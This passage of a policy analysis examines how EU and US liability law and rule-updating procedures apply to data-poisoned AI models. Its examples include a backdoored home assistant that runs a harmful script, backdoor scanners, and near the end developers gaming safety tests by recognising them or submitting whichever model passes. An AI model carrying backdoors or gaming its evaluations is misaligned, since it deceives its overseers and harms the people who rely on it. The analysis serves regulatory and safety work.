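None of this applies automatically, because each country has to write the Directive into its own law. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by late summer 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and five that had made no known public progress. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive alone does not impose duties on private companies, so a family in a country that has not yet written it into law would generally have to sue under the old law, although the country's courts should interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

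### The state-of-knowledge defence

A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the older directive, that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible at the time.

The home-assistant company could not claim that poisoning was unknown. Souly and colleagues published their study in October 2025 and Hu and colleagues published theirs a year later, both before the new Directive could apply to any product. The company's better argument is that the danger was known but no test could find this particular backdoor.

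Courts have disagreed about this kind of argument in cases about infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew of the risk but could not test blood for the virus. The English High Court rejected the defence, reasoning that a producer who knows of a risk and supplies the product anyway has to bear the cost. A Dutch court had accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV, because the available test could not detect the virus so soon after infection.

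The English approach would make almost every seller of a poisoned model liable, because the general risk is now public. Under the Dutch approach, liability would depend on what the available scanners could detect. Microsoft's scanner caught most backdoors with a fixed malicious output, and a backdoor that runs the same script every time has a fairly fixed output. The company has to prove the defect was undiscoverable, which will be difficult if it never ran a scan. A company that ran the best scanner and found nothing would have a much stronger case.

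A manufacturer can also lose the defence because of research published after the sale. Suppose no scanner could find the backdoor when the family bought the home assistant in January 2027, but in June researchers publish one that can, and the pipe bursts in November. The Directive takes account of knowledge from the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to send updates. A company that can still update the home assistant in June can't rely on what was known in January. It has five months to run the new scanner and replace the model. If it had sold a device it could not update, January would remain the relevant date.

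The result also depends on where the family lives. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except products of genetic engineering. The manufacturer could therefore owe full damages for a backdoor in Finland but none for the same backdoor in Germany.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, the family would rely mainly on state law and could sue for negligence, a defective product, or both.

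Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a scan costs $50,000, that the chance of a harmful backdoor is 1 in 1,000, and that such a backdoor would cause $100 million of damage. A scanner that catches 30% of backdoors would prevent an expected loss of:

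0.30 × 0.001 × $100,000,000 = $30,000

Skipping the scan would be reasonable. If researchers improve the scanner until it catches 80%, the expected saving rises to $80,000, and skipping the scan becomes negligent. The figures are invented, and courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the reasoning is common.

Product liability usually does not depend on carelessness. For a design flaw, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as a home assistant that checks commands before running them. For a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its intended design, most states hold the company liable however careful it was. A family's lawyer could argue that a poisoned model has a manufacturing defect because its developer never intended the backdoor. The company would answer that manufacturing defects affect only occasional units, whereas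 every copy of this model is the same.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, the family's claim about a script looks stronger than a patient's claim about false medical advice, even if poisoned pages caused both.

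| Question | EU Directive | US negligence | US product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the family prove carelessness? | No | Yes | Usually not, but often a safer alternative design |
| Is software covered? | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Does the attacker's act excuse the company? | No | Perhaps, if nobody could have foreseen it | Perhaps, if nobody could have foreseen it |
| Can the family claim for lost money alone? | No | Rarely | Rarely |

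Published research weakens the excuse in the third row, because a company can hardly call an attack unforeseeable after researchers have described it in detail. American claimants also have broad rights to see a company's internal documents before trial, rights that many European claimants have lacked.

### Whether liability keeps up better than rules

The case for relying on liability is that courts do not have to wait for a standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost two barges. No law required radios and few tug companies supplied them, but a federal appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. A court could apply the same reasoning to backdoor scanners as soon as a good one exists, even if CEN-CENELEC has not finished its cybersecurity standard. Liability also leaves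 the choice of precautions to the company, which knows more about its data than a regulator does.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and badly when companies can't afford to pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. Companies do know more than regulators about the risk of poisoned data, but they are especially unlikely to be sued over it because victims may not know it played a part. A rejected job applicant does not know that a web page influenced an AI system's ranking, and a family with a burst pipe may blame the plumber rather than an AI system.

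Suppose that only one victim in 20 traces the harm to the model and wins. Under the negligence formula, the better scanner was worth $80,000 in prevented harm. The company's own expected saving is only:

$80,000 × 0.05 = $4,000

The scan costs $50,000, so a company that considers only its own costs will skip it, even though a court would call that negligent. The Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions make a claim more likely to succeed, but they help only people who already suspect the product.

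Liability law can also be slow. Courts can adapt an old principle to a new danger, but only after someone has suffered harm and spent years in court. The EU took 39 years to write software explicitly into its product liability rules, and many member states were then late in applying them.

The objection that harm is hard to trace is stronger for the hiring tool than for the home assistant, where a suspicious script may remain on the family's computer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem in both cases by requiring developers to report confirmed backdoors before anyone has been harmed. They could also require companies to tell affected customers once a safeguard is in place. The family would then know whom to ask about the pipe, and the applicant would have a reason to demand a review of the ranking.

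## Ways to update rules faster

Courts can take account of new research without waiting for lawmakers, but a company learns what liability law required of it only after someone sues. Several other procedures let officials or standards bodies change technical rules in advance without passing a new law. They have not yet used all of these procedures under the AI Act, so some of the durations below come from other fields.

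| Procedure | Who decides | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Common specification | The European Commission and a committee of national governments | More than five years in one medical-device case |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or national governments object | Nearly four years from adoption to application in one cybersecurity case |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | A little over nine months for the AI Act's Code |
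| Regulatory sandbox | A national authority, for one product at a time | About 17 months from decree to first participants in Spain |
| Predetermined change control plan | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for one product at a time | More than five years from first proposal to final guidance on AI |

### Common specifications

A common specification is a technical text that the European Commission issues itself when the standards bodies have not produced a usable standard. Its *Article 41* page lists two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard without success, for example because the standards bodies refused or missed the deadline. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard on the same requirement, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period". The Commission then consults an advisory forum, and representatives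 of national governments vote on the text.

A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that chooses another solution must justify that it is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement.

For attacks such as data poisoning, the first condition was met when CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The second is doubtful because the draft cybersecurity standard could be ready in 2027, and the Act does not define "reasonable". A standard that always seems to be a year away could block the fallback indefinitely. The Commission has a better case for using the fallback on robustness to accidents, since none of the main drafts has that subject in its title.

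The European Commission cannot yet adopt common specifications for general-purpose models under the AI Act, because as of October 2026 it had not requested standards for them. This leaves out the developers of those models, who are best placed to check pretraining data.

Officials would also need to find experts who can write a poisoning test, just as the standards committee does. This can take years. A 2017 medical-device regulation required the Commission to write common specifications for products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, and the Commission adopted them in December 2022.

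Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, raises two further problems. The Commission wants to extend common specifications to more laws before reforming the standards system, which could create conflicting procedures. Copyright is also unresolved, which matters if officials want to reuse text from international standards that publishers sell.

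### Delegated acts and codes of practice

Through a delegated act, the Commission can change parts of a law where lawmakers have allowed it to. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can update the list of high-risk uses, the threshold for systemic risk and the required contents of technical documentation, among other things. It could therefore make providers document which poisoning tests they ran and what share of planted samples their filters caught. Providers could still report that they had run no tests, but inspectors would then know where to start.

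The lack of a robustness duty in Article 55 is one of the clearest gaps, but the Commission could not fill it with a delegated act. Only lawmakers can change the essential parts of a law, which is a sensible limit.

A quick change to the law may still have to wait for standards. In October 2021, the Commission used a delegated act to apply cybersecurity requirements to connected radio devices, such as baby monitors and smartwatches, from August 2024. The standards were late, so the Commission postponed the start by a year. It cited the standards in January 2025, but with restrictions. For example, a manufacturer that let users go without a password gained no presumption of conformity on that point.

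Codes of practice avoid this wait because they contain the practical guidance themselves. Independent experts began work on the AI Act's Code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants and published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal target. A revision to add poisoning tests could be quicker. But companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and those that sign gain no presumption of conformity. These weaknesses probably explain some of the speed, because companies have less reason to fight over a text they can decline.

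### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, usually before release. Under the AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and at the end the company receives a report it can show to assessors. The authority does not fine a company that follows the plan in good faith, but the company remains liable for any harm. According to the European Parliament, each EU country should have a sandbox running by August 2027. Spain created the legal basis for a pilot in November 2023 and selected 12 AI systems for it in April 2025.

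A sandbox can show officials which rules companies are able to follow, although it doesn't change the rules itself. The maker of the hiring tool could run several backdoor scanners on models in which the authority had planted triggers. The results would help both sides decide what "appropriate" protection means. Other companies would benefit only if the authority published enough of the results, and companies may resist publication.

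Tamponi and colleagues want separate sandboxes for different sectors, because a facility that suits hiring software may lack the patient data needed to test a medical scanner. Each product in a sandbox also takes up a lot of officials' time. If places are scarce, companies with lawyers who can write a good application are likely to get them. An authority that has helped design a product's tests may also be reluctant to criticise that product later.

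### A repository of tests

The same researchers propose a way to update tests for a whole sector at once. General standards would set shared terms and principles, while sector standards would list the disturbances to expect in a field such as medical imaging and link each one to tests and countermeasures. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of current tests, benchmarks and experience reports. Providers could propose new methods, which would serve only as guidance until the standards bodies adopted them. Tamponi and colleagues cite a warning that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

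Comparing two medical studies shows why a general standard is not enough. Both used neural networks to detect disease in images. The first looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its researchers attacked the model with six methods at three strengths each. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and its researchers trained the model on images from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Neither test can replace the other, and neither was designed to find poisoned training data, so the repository would need separate tests for that.

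The Commission's own researchers want a few general standards that are also clear enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. The Commission is more flexible in its formal request to the standards bodies, where it allows specifications for particular sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options.

The proposal's weak point is its legal force. The presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's review of a fixed text. If a standard required providers to pass whatever tests the repository currently listed, private standards bodies could change what counts as compliance without official approval. Making the repository advisory would avoid this problem, but providers could then ignore it.

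Authorities could instead use the repository as evidence of the state of the art, which the Act already requires providers to take into account. A provider that skipped a listed poisoning test would then have to explain why. This would not require amending the Act, but it would give companies less certainty than a harmonised standard. Someone would also have to pay to maintain the repository. The OECD already has a catalogue of such tools and metrics, but Tamponi and colleagues describe it as out of date.

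### The October 2026 standards reform

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standards. One problem with the old system is that it adapts poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let the Commission use outside technical specifications under certain conditions. Standards bodies could also issue interim documents that help companies show conformity before the full standard is ready. The Commission estimates that these and other measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

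Four years is still too slow for data poisoning. Even EN 18286, which took nearly 41 months, came too late to prevent the postponement of the high-risk duties. The comparison is rough because the Commission may have calculated its average from a different starting point, but it suggests that shortening the full procedure will not be enough.

Interim documents are more promising because drafters could release a test for data poisoning while they were still debating the rest of a cybersecurity standard. But if the test turned out to be poor, companies might already have relied on it to sell products.

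The Commission could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation, points out that these other organisations write many of the most important computing standards. It says the change would probably reduce delays. But it warns that the proposal's procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV, a separate package of changes to EU product law, and says common specifications should stay a last resort.

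In the press release *New Standardisation Regulation* (EUbusiness, 2026), three small-business groups share the worry about fragmentation and ask for secure funding so that their experts can keep attending committees. They welcome the wider use of technical specifications, which could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner.

Parliament and the Council still have to approve the reform, and writing a standard requested under it would then take time. The reform is therefore unlikely to produce a test for data poisoning before the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027.

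### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans shorten the wait for permission to fix a product, whereas the procedures above change the rules or the evidence about them. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the specific changes they expect to make and assesses the benefits and risks of each one. The plan should also explain how they will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The device must keep the same intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn a lung scanner into a heart scanner.

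The FDA first suggested this approach for AI in April 2019. Congress gave the agency explicit authority in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The procedure took years to create, but a manufacturer with an approved plan can use it as soon as a problem appears.

### Retraining a clinic's model

Suppose an American clinic uses a model to find active tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The manufacturer discovers that one hospital labelled healed scars as active disease in the training data. The model has learned to flag scars, so some patients are getting unnecessary tests. The manufacturer corrects the labels and retrains the model.

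Without an approved plan, the manufacturer may need to submit a new application. For most such devices, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. With a plan that covers retraining on corrected data, the manufacturer can release the new model once it passes the agreed tests. A plan that mentions only adding scans from new hospitals might not cover this retraining.

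The agreed tests can also cause problems if their data is mislabelled. Suppose the plan requires the model to flag at least 90% of the 500 scans labelled "active" in a fixed test set. The same hospital supplied some of these scans, and 50 of them show only healed scars.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Active cases flagged, out of 450 | 414 (92%) | 423 (94%) |
| Healed scars flagged, out of 50 | 46 | 5 |
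| Score on the fixed test set | 460 ÷ 500 = 92% | 428 ÷ 500 = 85.6% |

The retrained model finds more disease and raises far fewer false alarms, but it fails the test. The manufacturer has to correct the test set as well, and a good plan would explain how. The plan should not let the manufacturer make the corrections alone, because it could change labels to hide the model's errors. Radiologists who had not seen either model's answers could correct the labels instead.

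If someone had planted the bad data with a trigger, the plan would also need a test of whether the trigger still worked. A plan written before anyone had thought of that attack would probably not include that test, which is the main limit of approving changes in advance.

In the meantime, the clinic can stop using the model and have radiologists read every scan, or go back to a version from before the hospital's data arrived, if the manufacturer kept one and it is still safe to use.

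The AI Act might give a European manufacturer similar flexibility, because it does not require a new assessment for changes that were planned and documented at the first one. But that rule is for systems that continue to learn after sale, so it may not cover a single retraining. The manufacturer would also have to satisfy medical-device law.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity officials already update some technical requirements every week. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix every flaw on a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. The usual deadline for newer flaws was two weeks. CISA can add a flaw to the list without changing the order.

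CISA's list of exploited software flaws seems to have led organisations to fix them faster. Bitsight, a security-ratings company, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. This comparison overstates the list's effect, because organisations would have hurried to fix many of the listed flaws anyway. Even with the list, fixes took months, so updating a rule quickly does not ensure quick compliance.

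CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited flaws only if it has a catalogue number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. A poisoned model would often fail the last test, since its users may have no patch to install. The same approach would work better for poisoned datasets and web addresses, which developers could immediately exclude from future training.

European cybersecurity standards have also moved faster than those for AI. The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025, and the first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took about 21 months, compared with roughly 38 for EN 18286. Both standards are general, but the cybersecurity drafters had decades of established practice to draw on. More than 30 other cybersecurity standards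 are in preparation, and those for particular products will build on the general principles. This resembles the layers that Tamponi and colleagues want for AI, although it is too early to tell how well the product standards will work.

### What speed costs

Duties that change often are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. If the repository changed four times a year and each change required €10,000 of testing, a company would spend €40,000 a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, but 0.004% for one with €1 billion. Fixed update dates, with exceptions for attacks already under way, would make the cost easier to plan for.

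Fast procedures can also move political decisions away from elected politicians. Parliament can veto a delegated act but not a common specification, and it has no vote on a private standards body's list of tests. This matters little when experts replace one backdoor detector with a better one, but much more when they decide how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject or how many cases of tuberculosis a scanner may miss. Lawmakers could decide how much harm is acceptable and let experts update the methods for measuring it. In practice these tasks overlap, because choosing a test can include a hidden decision about whose errors count.

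Large companies have a strong position in the existing system. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the European AI standards committee and found that 55% came from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). In a letter to the Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry had a majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It put the membership at more than 200 and had no official breakdown. The European Ombudsman has since noted that the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation.

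Companies have knowledge that a committee needs, and their holding a majority does not prove capture. But shorter deadlines favour those who can assign staff to a draft immediately. In a repository, a large developer could also propose tests that its own products already pass and its rivals' do not. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ explains that the October reform would require standards bodies to publish who took part in developing each standard. That would make such behaviour easier to spot. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published in December, calls for stronger representation of small companies.

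Developers may also learn to pass a test without solving the problem behind it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it was running, which regulators exposed in 2015. A developer can get a similar result without cheating so openly. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer trains 20 versions and submits whichever one passes:

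chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The real chance would be lower if the versions were similar, but the problem remains. Updating the test frequently helps because developers have less time to adapt to it. A public repository makes the problem worse if it includes the test samples, since developers can train on them. The standards bodies could publish the method and its known weaknesses, keep the samples secret, and require developers to report how many versions they tried.
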